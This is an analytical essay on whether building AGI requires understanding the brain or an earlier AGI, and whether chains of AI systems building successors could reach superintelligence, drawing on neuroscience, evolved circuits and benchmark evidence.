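# Whether building artificial general intelligence requires an earlier one, and whether a chain of AI systems could lead to superintelligence

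## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine about as capable as a typical person across most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence (ASI) is a machine far more capable than people across the same range. Researchers disagree about how to get from present AI systems to either. One argument is that because brains are the only known things with general intelligence, engineers must find out how a brain's parts connect and what they compute before they can build its equal. But brains may be too complicated for human researchers to work out, in which case a machine cleverer than those researchers would have to do it, and building AGI would require an earlier AGI.

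Another line of thought does not rely on the brain. AI systems already help engineers write code and run experiments, and better systems should help more. A series of systems, each doing much of the work of building the next, might then surpass human ability. In both ideas one AI comes before another, but they make different claims and, on a strict reading, exclude each other.

Researchers have wanted to describe intelligence before building it since the field began. In 1955, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", proposed a summer workshop based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes this conjecture. McCarthy did not say that the description had to come from neuroscience, but others later did.

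### AGI and superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. This is a fairly low bar, since the median human is not a neuroscientist and a machine that only just met the definition might be no use in a neuroscience laboratory. However, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already beat people at many tasks while lacking generality.

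*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* sets a more demanding goal, a model that covers the full range of human problem solving, though it need not solve problems the way people do. Two people who disagree about how close AGI is may simply be using different standards for it.

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and the system must reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, they could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem, so no machine would ever count as better than people.

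The older definition compares the machine with individuals. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. A machine could meet this definition and still be less capable than a large research institute. Both definitions exclude narrow AI, which is capable in only one domain, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is. Both also imply that every superintelligence is a general intelligence, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explicitly derives this from Good's wording. This implication creates a problem for the prior-AGI argument.

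### Four things "solving the brain" can mean

Someone who says researchers must solve the brain first could mean any of four tasks, which vary enormously in difficulty.

**Mapping the wiring** of a nervous system produces a connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. The map alone does not explain what the circuit does. An article from the World Economic Forum (2020) separates the descriptive work of tracing connections from the theoretical work of finding out what a brain's learning aims at and which rules it follows. The standard cautionary example is the stomatogastric ganglion of crustaceans, a cluster of about thirty neurons. Biologists have its connectome and have studied it for decades, but according to a book quoted in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, they still cannot fully explain how even small parts of it work.

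**Finding the learning algorithms.** The aim is to describe, at a level a programmer could use, how a brain learns from experience and chooses what to do. A related target is how genes and growth set up a brain able to learn. This job may be far smaller than the brain's wiring suggests. The physicist Gros (2011), in *Emotional control*, reasons that the human genome has too few genes to spell out many specific neural algorithms, so perhaps a few hundred general working principles would give a basic understanding of the brain, with the rest arising through self-organisation. The crustacean ganglion is a small-scale example. It produces a rhythm through a complicated mechanism, but *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* points out that a programmer can write a rhythm in a single line of code.

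A **whole brain emulation** is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave like it. Building one requires a great deal of measurement but possibly little insight into how the brain works. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), twelve researchers answered the title question. One of them, Arjun Bharioke of the Institute of Molecular and Clinical Ophthalmology in Basel, said that a replica would not satisfy him. He would claim to understand a circuit once he could predict what a given neuron in it was going to do.

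Most of the twelve doubted that anyone will ever explain everything the brain does. Botond Roska, also in Basel, noted that even a full cell-by-cell account of its circuits would still leave each cell, gene and protein to explain. Peter Dayan of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics put the chance of a complete understanding at essentially zero. He did not seem very troubled, since a coarse description can be good enough to predict behaviour or design a treatment.

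Dileep George, an AI researcher at DeepMind, gave the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre a definition of understanding the brain that fits none of these neatly. He said it involves building systems that have human flexibility and common sense and learn from as little data as people do, then mapping those systems onto the brain's microcircuits. By that definition, nobody can understand the brain before building AGI, because building something very like AGI is part of understanding the brain.

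### The prior-AGI argument

The argument that AGI needs an earlier AGI is a reconstruction. Its parts come from several authors, and some of them would reject the conclusion. It runs:

1. Building AGI requires working out the brain's organisation.
2. Human researchers cannot do this unaided.
3. A sufficiently capable AI could.

Therefore nobody can build AGI without the help of an earlier AGI or superintelligence.

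Some papers argue directly that building AGI requires knowledge of the brain. Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, hold that engineers need a solid grasp of the principles behind biological intelligence before they can build AGI, though they need not copy the brain. Planes and birds fly differently, they note, but the same aerodynamics governs both, and they think the field lacks an equivalent for intelligence. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) goes further and treats a comprehensive understanding of cognitive processes and their neural bases as a requirement.

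Many statements that sound similar are weaker. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls limited knowledge of biological brains "one major obstacle", which allows that there may be ways around it. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, in an interview reported by BigDATAwire (2017), called the human brain the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible and concluded that it was worth studying. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) uses the brain's layout as a guide for building AGI but grants that a machine need not obey biological constraints. These statements give reasons to study neuroscience, but the argument needs the stronger claim that there is no other way to build AGI, which some neuroscientists dispute. Thomas Naselaris of the University of Minnesota told Quanta Magazine (2025) that AI research is finding new routes to intelligence,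 not re-creating human biology.

Gros is the most direct source for the claim that people cannot build artificial general intelligence unaided, and describes a "complexity conundrum". If higher intelligence always requires a more complex architecture, the complexity a mind can handle might always fall short of the complexity of the machinery that produces it, and no mind could then fully understand its own workings. Gros calls this hand-waving, with many open ends, and offers it only as a possible reason why neuroscience has proved so hard. Emily Murphy, a law professor among the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's twelve, made the point more plainly when she said she does not think any single human brain could understand something so complicated. But no single person understands a modern aircraft either, and a limit on what one person can understand does not settle what a few thousand people can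 do together. Murphy herself went on to ask how a community might express knowledge that its members hold collectively.

Gros thinks that people could still reach human-level AI by trial and error, for instance with evolutionary algorithms, even if the conundrum is real. He therefore supports the second premise but denies the first. His idea also makes the third premise harder to defend. If human-level minds cannot understand a human brain, then a machine with a merely human-level mind presumably cannot either, and the helper would have to be much more capable than AGI requires.

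Even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that nothing less than an AGI would do. The third premise is only that a sufficiently capable AI would be enough. Narrower systems might also help neuroscientists, and some already do. The Caltech Science Exchange's *How Can AI Advance Understanding of the Brain?* describes AI that makes sense of recordings too large for people to go through, and AI models that serve as models of the brain. For the conclusion to follow, a defender has to claim that *only* an AGI or a superintelligence could work out the brain's organisation, which is much harder to argue for.

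The phrase "the brain's organisation" may also change its meaning partway through the argument. The first premise is most plausible if the phrase means the learning algorithms, which are roughly what Alpcan and colleagues mean by principles, and the second if it means everything the brain does. If it means the algorithms throughout, the second premise weakens. Pieter Goltstein, one of the neuroscientists who told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre that nobody will ever understand every detail, added that people can certainly understand basic principles. If it means every detail throughout, the first premise weakens, because it is hard to see why an engineer would need all of that. The essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* uses this difference to explain how some neuroscientists can expect their project to take centuries while its author, on what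 he admits is a gut feeling, expects brain-inspired AGI within decades.

The conclusion also leads to a regress. If building an AGI requires the help of an earlier AGI, then that earlier one needed a helper too, and so on without end. Calling the first helper a superintelligence doesn't avoid this, because a superintelligence is a general intelligence and the same requirement applies to it. Since there was a time when no AI of any kind existed, the strict conclusion implies that nobody will ever build AGI. That isn't a contradiction, and it may be true, but it is an odd result for an argument meant to establish what AGI needs. Anyone who expects AGI to arrive must either reject one of the premises or identify a first helper that falls short of AGI.

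### The chain, and the aim of going straight to superintelligence

The bootstrapping claim is that each AI system will do much of the work of building a more capable successor, and that this chain will reach superintelligence. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes a current version from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Clark says that systems may soon be able to design, build and train their successors, so that each version of Claude could build the next without human involvement. Neither version of the claim requires anyone to understand how a brain works.

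This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for quite different things. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, trace its popularity to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who extended Good's argument, and complain that people have used it inconsistently since. At its loosest it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology. Genewein and colleagues mean AI that contributes to its own research and development, so that better systems contribute more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds "We are not there yet". A month earlier, the research agenda of the company's Anthropic Institute had used it for AI speeding up AI research, and by that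 definition the company was already seeing signs of it, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", where AI is enough to make progress speed up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Full automation does not guarantee that, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Genewein and colleagues' definition is the most useful of these, provided that one also says how much of the work the AI does.

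Some people add that developers will, or should, go straight to superintelligence. The first claim is a forecast and the second a recommendation, and someone can accept either while rejecting the other. A superintelligence is by definition a general intelligence, so a developer could skip only the stage at which machines are at about the human level. At least one company, Recursive Superintelligence, has put the higher goal in its name. The Information reported in 2026 that the start-up had raised $650 million to develop a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", which is close to DeepMind's tens of thousands of experts. The company plans to use AI to build that system, so it skips AGI as a goal but still relies on a chain of AI systems.

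Most of these claims could be true even if others are false. Neuroscientists might find the brain's learning algorithms on their own, in which case AGI would depend on the brain but not on an earlier AGI. Engineers might build the first AGI with no help from neuroscience, and the chain could start from there. A chain could also run for several generations without getting close to superintelligence, because each step gained less than the one before. Superintelligence doesn't need a chain either. Recursive improvement is only one of the four pathways from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. The others are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and large collectives of AGI agents working together.

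The prior-AGI claim conflicts with the bootstrapping claim. If building an AGI requires help from an earlier AGI, then no chain that starts from today's systems can reach one, however good each system is at improving the next. A weaker version of the prior-AGI claim, that people need help from capable AI that is not yet general, is compatible with the chain and describes its early steps.

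## Does building a general intelligence require understanding the brain?

The prior-AGI argument assumes that nobody can build AGI without first working out how the brain is organised. If engineers can build it without that knowledge, they don't need an earlier AGI to find it for them, and the argument fails. Some people support the assumption by saying that only a software copy of the brain could match its abilities. Others point out that the brain learns from very little data, and conclude that engineers must find out how it does this.

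### Whether only a copy would do

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to the book's first edition, summarizes their argument. It holds that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave. But the brain is a complex system, which roughly means that it keeps evolving, never settles into equilibrium and responds differently in different contexts. According to the argument, mathematics cannot supply predictive models of such systems.

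The formal part of the case rests on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over time along one history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round, since $\frac{1}{2}(1.5 + 0.6) = 1.05$. But a single player who keeps playing loses about 5% a round, since a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, and $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$.

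Machine learning has a related weakness. A system that learns from $n$ examples tries to make its average error on them small:

$$\text{average error} = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here $f$ is the model, each $x$ is an input, each $y$ is the right answer for that input and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mistake. This average reliably predicts future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing.

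This argument shows less than they need. A system may cope with new conditions even if nothing guarantees that it will. The gamble is also non-ergodic, yet anyone can model it with a coin and two numbers. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, but then their argument depends mostly on complexity and little on ergodicity. People also learn from a limited past and act in a changing world, and the two define intelligence as responding well to such a world without preparation. Yet they are materialists, so by their own account a physical mechanism does this in people.

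Rapaport objects that the book moves from "no known mathematics can model this" to "no mathematics could". Proving the second claim would require something like the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever finish running. The book contains no such proof and relies on the opinions of eminent physicists.

His other objection matters more for the first premise. He distinguishes simulating a behaviour, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from emulating it, which also requires using the same method. AGI requires only that a machine's abilities fall somewhere within the human range, so simulation is enough. The simulation needn't be perfect either. People drive and hold conversations using very incomplete models of the world, and a self-driving car is worth having if it causes fewer serious accidents than human drivers.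 The impossibility of emulating a brain is little evidence about whether AGI is possible, unless there is an argument that only emulation could produce general ability.

Chatbots have weakened an earlier version of the case. Landgrebe and Smith argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that AGI must be able to emulate human dialogue, and that no program can do so because mathematics cannot model the behaviour found in it. Chatbots now converse, although nobody has since produced a mathematical theory of conversation. Rapaport allowed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably gave replies appropriate to a whole conversation, though he denied that it understood them. If this doesn't count as emulating dialogue, then "emulation" means more than a machine needs in order to do what people do.

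There is a further problem with using this argument to show that AGI needs an earlier AGI. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that people can create the necessary mathematics even with the help of optimisation algorithms, and they think no machine will ever be generally intelligent. Their argument therefore supports the first premise only by ruling out the machine helper that the third premise relies on.

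### Learning from little data

The other argument for the premise is about data efficiency. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) argue that building AGI requires finding out what lets the human brain learn from so little data. Machines of the time needed orders of magnitude more data than people did, even for very simple tasks. The paper supports this claim with David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no search algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem.

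A small case shows the equivalent result for learning. Suppose eight objects are each labelled "yes" or "no", and a learner has seen the labels of six. There are four ways to label the other two. If all four are equally likely, any method of guessing will get one of the two right on average, the same as tossing a coin. A learner can do better only if some labellings are more likely than others and its built-in assumptions favour the likely ones. Researchers call these assumptions inductive biases. A system with more of them learns faster but can learn fewer kinds of thing.

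People learn quickly across a wide range of problems, so the brain must have a good set of biases. George and colleagues call the brain proof that such a set exists. That seems right, but the theorem doesn't specify where an engineer has to get the biases. A bias is useful because it fits the world, so a researcher could start by studying the world, or try many biases and keep those that work. Elsewhere in the paper, George and colleagues write that looking into the brain "helps to speed up" the search, which is a much weaker claim than saying the search requires it.

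The method it recommends can also work with rather little knowledge of the brain. George and colleagues suggest keeping a feature of the brain only if it matches some regularity in the world and makes learning or inference more efficient in a computer model. They built their own vision system, the Recursive Cortical Network, while most of the visual cortex remained unexplained. It represents the outlines of objects separately from their surfaces because the visual cortex appears to process the two in parallel streams.

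It is also unclear how data-efficient an AGI must be. A machine that matched a typical person on most cognitive tasks would be an AGI even if it had read far more than anyone could in a lifetime. It would still need some data efficiency, because people can pick up an unfamiliar job from a few examples. A machine might learn its general abilities from an enormous amount of data and still learn new tasks from very little, but this has to be tested by experiment.

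### What a circuit does and how it does it

Steven Byrnes, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, agrees that the brain probably does some useful things in ways nobody will be able to unravel, but denies that this matters much. He argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so those regularities should explain why a circuit is useful.

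Byrnes is most confident of this for the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. He thinks of it as a fairly uniform machine that learns to predict its inputs and to choose outputs that bring rewards. A learning procedure can be far simpler than what it learns. An adult's cortex holds the results of decades of learning, so anyone who traces its wiring has to separate what it has learned from how it learns. An engineer needs only the learning procedure and experience to train it on.

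He is less confident about the older parts of the brain that control instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, in which case there would be no simple description of what it computes. He concludes, while admitting it sounds weird, that the main principles of human intelligence may be much easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with a hundred neurons, because researchers know which human abilities they are aiming for, but nobody can tell which details of the worm matter.

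In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described intelligence as many specialised subsystems that depend on each other, and blamed much of AI's early failure on the search for a single essence. If he was right, engineers would have to find a whole set of parts that work together rather than one simple procedure. But they wouldn't have to copy the human set, and he called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template".

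The argument from function to code works well against the idea that engineers must know everything the brain does. It is weaker against the narrower idea that they must know its learning algorithms, because Byrnes himself expects progress to come from people who combine neuroscience with psychology and a sense of what useful algorithms look like. Rejecting the narrower idea requires an example of someone building a working device without knowing the principles it works by.

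### A circuit that nobody designed

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced such a case in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes it in detail. He used a 100-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose components and connections software can rearrange. A string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell did and which neighbours it was connected to. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

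This would be trivial with a clock, but the circuit had none. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while each cycle of the tones lasts about a hundred thousand times longer. According to Thompson, many people thought it couldn't be done.

Thompson began with fifty random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played the resulting circuit ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the computer bred the other 49 by recombining and mutating good ones. At first no circuit could distinguish the tones. After 220 generations the best one was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500 it was giving the right output apart from rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100. The run took two or three weeks, during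 which Thompson was busy with another project.

Thompson then tried to find out which parts mattered. He fixed the outputs of cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary. A few of these had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. The circuit also depended on temperature. Putting a 60-watt bulb near the chip, or opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, the best version lost about 7% of its score, and evolution needed another hundred generations to restore perfect performance.

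In later probing, the circuit seemed completely inactive during an input pulse, but within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, its output reflected the pulse's length.

Thompson could not fully explain the circuit because the method did not require it to be understandable. Engineers normally divide a design into parts and restrict how the parts affect each other, so they can understand each part separately. Designing his circuit on paper would have meant tracking the physics of every piece of metal and silicon at once. The evolutionary procedure tested only what the circuit did, so the circuit could use any physical effect that improved its score.

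Byrnes, who puts the number of logic gates at 37, uses the circuit to show that a simple function can have a baffling mechanism. For the first premise, I think it matters more that a builder may not need to know the principles either. Thompson had a way to vary circuits and a way to score them, and he didn't first have to discover how to time a tone without a clock.

Thompson did need to understand the task well enough to design a score that rewarded progress on it. His earlier experiments failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold that separates a digital 0 from a 1, which gave no credit for small improvements. Anyone who hopes to reach AGI in a similar way needs tests that reward progress towards generality, and these are much harder to devise than a test for telling two tones apart. The experiment also involved only a hundred cells and one narrow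 task, so it proves only that people can build something before they understand how it works, not how far this approach can go.

### Birds and aircraft

The usual analogy is with flight. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977 that people still didn't understand feathers but could fly. The analogy is a good reply to the view that a machine must copy the brain's materials or anatomy. But Alpcan and colleagues use it to argue that engineers do need principles. Both uses are fair, and the analogy doesn't show which applies to intelligence.

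The comparison with flight also has a more basic problem, which is that flight is one function, while AGI requires a wide range of abilities. Anybody can see whether a machine has left the ground. Aircraft can't do most of what birds do, such as finding food, landing on a twig or raising young, but that doesn't matter because we wanted them only to fly. If a single principle underlies all the abilities AGI needs, as lift underlies flight, engineers might find it without paying much attention to brains. If Yudkowsky was right in 2002 that there is no such principle, a machine with one impressive ability may be no closer to having the rest.

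### What neural networks show

Engineers make today's neural networks by a process closer to Thompson's than to aircraft design. They choose an architecture and a score, and training then adjusts billions of numbers to improve the score. The artificial neuron is only loosely based on biology. Enthusiasts said that early networks shared the brain's parallel architecture, and Yudkowsky joked that they should have compared the networks to an earthworm's brain at most. Nobody has yet worked out how the brain is organised, so whatever current systems can do is possible without that knowledge.

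Genewein and colleagues' list of AI achievements from 2026 includes a proof, credited to OpenAI, of a result about finite-time blow-up in the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In finite-time blow-up, a solution stops being well behaved after a limited time. The list also includes a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These results test whether a system can find long arguments that nobody had written down before, which it couldn't have memorised. They don't cover work whose results no computer can check, and Lean doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving.

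In another example, an AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This tests sustained, consistent work on a large project. But the AI didn't have to decide what the new program should do, because it was translating an existing one, and deciding what to build is a large part of a software engineer's job. Both examples were also selected because they succeeded, and there is no record of how often similar attempts failed. Genewein and colleagues say that work at this level is still very expensive.

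Benchmarks do record failures, but they are flawed too. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a system can fix real faults in public software, and the best reported scores were near 80%. Landgrebe and Smith recount that OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The staff also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, probably because these were in the training data. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that includes private code, leading models scored only about 23% when it came out in 2025, though its tasks are also longer and harder.

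Landgrebe and Smith take this as evidence that the scores exaggerate what the systems can do. Leaked solutions would have that effect, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes scores too low. They concede that a bad test can't show that an ability is absent. They also predict that machines will fail on sequences missing from their training material, but new proofs look like counterexamples. They could reasonably answer that mathematics has fixed rules and isn't the kind of open environment they had in mind. But then evidence from mathematics and code doesn't tell us much about whether a machine could run a school or calm a frightened patient.

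So the present approach may not be enough for AGI. A theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, but as Landgrebe and Smith point out, it doesn't show that training will find the right settings. They also think that much human skill is practical and unconscious, and that no training data for it could exist. Even Rapaport, who defends AGI, thought in 2023 that language models only appeared to reason, plan and revise their beliefs. George and colleagues thought that networks trained for particular tasks lacked common sense, by which they meant a model of the world that one can use to answer many kinds of questions. For example, someone who hears that Sally hammered a nail into the floor can picture the scene and say that the nail was vertical. Their description of deep learning as "incredibly narrow" no longer fits systems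 that write proofs and port software, but the concern that such systems lack reliable models of the everyday world remains.

Even if all these critics are right that something is missing, that doesn't show it has to come from neuroscience. Rapaport wants to add the kind of symbolic reasoning that AI researchers have worked on for decades. George and colleagues want to look in the brain, but they present it as a good place to search, and I can't find an argument in their paper that it is the only one. The first premise holds only if every other source would fail, and the failure of one method so far is weak evidence of that.

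### As general as a person, or working like one

People who disagree about the first premise often have different machines in mind. One is as general as a person, meaning it can do most of the mental work a typical person can, by whatever means. The other works like a person, using the same or similar algorithms. In Rapaport's terms, the first simulates human abilities and the second emulates them.

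Building a machine that works like a person requires understanding the brain almost by definition. An engineer might build one by luck, but nobody could confirm that it worked like a brain without knowing how brains work. How much one would have to know depends on how closely the machine must resemble a brain. If it only has to share the cortex's way of learning, Byrnes may be right that the job is manageable. Copying a particular person would require knowing more. Some physicalists argue that a computer could in principle simulate a brain because brains obey physical laws. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this would require the equations and starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, which nobody has any way to measure. Their reply has some force against an exact physical copy, but a whole brain emulation might need far less detail.

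The premise has much less support if AGI means a machine as general as a person, as it does here. The theorem about learning shows that such a machine needs good assumptions, and the brain is one place to find them. Thompson's circuit and today's neural networks show that people can build things that work without knowing the principles behind them, although neither shows that this will continue all the way to general intelligence. Someone could still claim that only a machine that works like a person can be as general as one. That claim would support the premise, but it needs its own argument, and the argument from complex systems relies on it without proving it.

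## Could people work out the brain's organisation without a more capable machine?

Even if engineers had to learn how the brain is organised before they could build AGI, the prior-AGI argument would still depend on its other two premises, that human researchers cannot learn this unaided and that a sufficiently capable AI could.

People who doubt that human researchers could work out the brain's organisation may mean that they would never succeed, that they would take a very long time, or that AGI will arrive before they finish. Only the claim that they would never succeed supports the conclusion that AGI requires an earlier AGI. If the work is merely slow, a machine helper would save time but isn't strictly necessary. If AGI arrives before neuroscientists finish, its builders will have managed without a full account of the brain, which contradicts the premise that they needed one.

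Since narrow AI already helps neuroscientists, "unaided" has to mean without the help of a machine that has general intelligence.

### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves published the article "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake all human abilities by about 2045, an event he calls the singularity. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long extracts from the article and from Kurzweil's reply.

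Kurzweil based his forecast on what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, according to which information technology improves exponentially. Allen and Greaves objected that faster computers would not be enough without far more capable software, which they thought required a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had barely begun to acquire.

Allen and Greaves also thought that understanding the brain would become harder. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so each discovery adds to the list of things that need explaining. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". According to Innovation Toronto, Allen told Forbes that engineering a brain was like a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine.

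Allen and Greaves thought a singularity might happen one day, but argued that people would be too slow to bring it about soon. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks their case into three ways of getting the software: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of them would work by 2045. He pointed out that brain science advances irregularly, through unexpected discoveries such as neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to change its own connections. AI Impacts concluded that Allen and Greaves's article didn't have enough evidence to settle even how fast progress would be, because Allen had no measure of how far brain science had come or how far it had to go.

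Kurzweil replied that a limit on one method needn't limit progress. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they moved to a new technology and computing kept improving. His main argument was that the genome is too small to describe every circuit in the brain separately. If every circuit were unique, a description of the brain's design would need hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the design comes from the genome, which he estimated holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for a brain with about 100 trillion connections. He concluded that most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. He thought the cortex had about a billion pattern-recognising units, and that anyone who understood the pattern would not have to study every copy. Experience later adds a great deal of information, but AI systems can learn from experience too.

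The genome's size limits how long the brain's recipe can be, but not how hard the resulting brain is to understand. For example, 1,800 bits (225 bytes) were enough to specify Thompson's evolved circuit, yet he couldn't fully explain how it worked. A genome also needs living cells to read it and years of growth to turn it into a brain, and Kurzweil granted that this translation is not straightforward. Kurzweil's argument makes it more likely that the brain has general principles that people could find, but it does not show that they will be easy to find.

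### Whether a mind can understand itself

According to an old saying, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. Gros's "complexity conundrum" is a more careful version. Unlike the complexity brake, the saying would support the claim that people will never understand the brain.

Understanding something rarely requires keeping the state of every part in mind at once, which is probably impossible for a person to do with their own neurons. Kurzweil mentions, while making a different point, that nobody can predict where a particular gas molecule will go, yet people can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. If the brain has similar regularities, a person could learn them without tracking its cells.

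The saying also compares one brain with one mind, but researchers can write things down, divide up the work and use computers for calculations that no one could do by hand, as with the aircraft that no single person understands. There may still be a limit on what a group of researchers can work out, but nobody has derived one from the complexity of a single brain.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, raise the same worry but make it depend on how simple the brain is. If the brain is simple, they write, a person can guess a model of it and correct the guess through experiments. If it isn't, this method may never lead to the right model. The old saying assumes that the brain isn't simple in this sense, but researchers would need to find out whether that's true.

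Even if people as they are now could never work out the brain's organisation, the help they needed would not have to come from a machine. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* ends by predicting that a singularity will need a much smarter breed of human. That is speculative, but so is a superintelligent machine neuroscientist, and the prior-AGI argument gives no reason to rule out the smarter humans while relying on the machine.

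### Neuroscience methods on a known machine

Neuroscientists cannot easily check whether their methods reveal how a brain works, because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording therefore tested these methods on a chip that engineers do understand, the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced how all 3,510 transistors were connected. That team had used the map to build an exact simulation, so Jonas and Kording could record the voltage on every wire and disable any part.

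They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, although they simulated only the start-up of each game. They also knew what a good explanation would look like. An electrical engineering student could draw a diagram of how a processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic.

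The first method used an algorithm that groups neurons by their connections. It sorted the transistors in one region of the chip into several types. The transistors in some of these groups shared a job, such as holding a value between clock ticks. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not explain how the chip computes.

Jonas and Kording then disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to part of a brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and any of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, which one game happened to need at that moment. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that the chip had a transistor specifically for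 *Donkey Kong*.

Recordings of the chip's activity were also misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. In a brain, a neuroscientist might take this as a sign that a cell represents brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting it. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms that resembled brain waves but were only by-products of the computation.

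Two further methods recovered some real facts. One, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the future activity of another. It correctly found that the chip's decoders influence its status bits, but in *Pitfall* it missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, influences the other registers. The other method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Finding the clock is a start, but it doesn't explain how the chip adds or follows a program.

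Jonas and Kording conclude that better data will not produce understanding by itself. They had perfect data on a machine far simpler than a mouse's brain, but the standard methods didn't lead them to the diagram a student could draw. They add that a chip differs from a brain in many ways, and that the games they ran on it used many functions at once. A program that did the same sum over and over might have made the effects of damage much easier to interpret.

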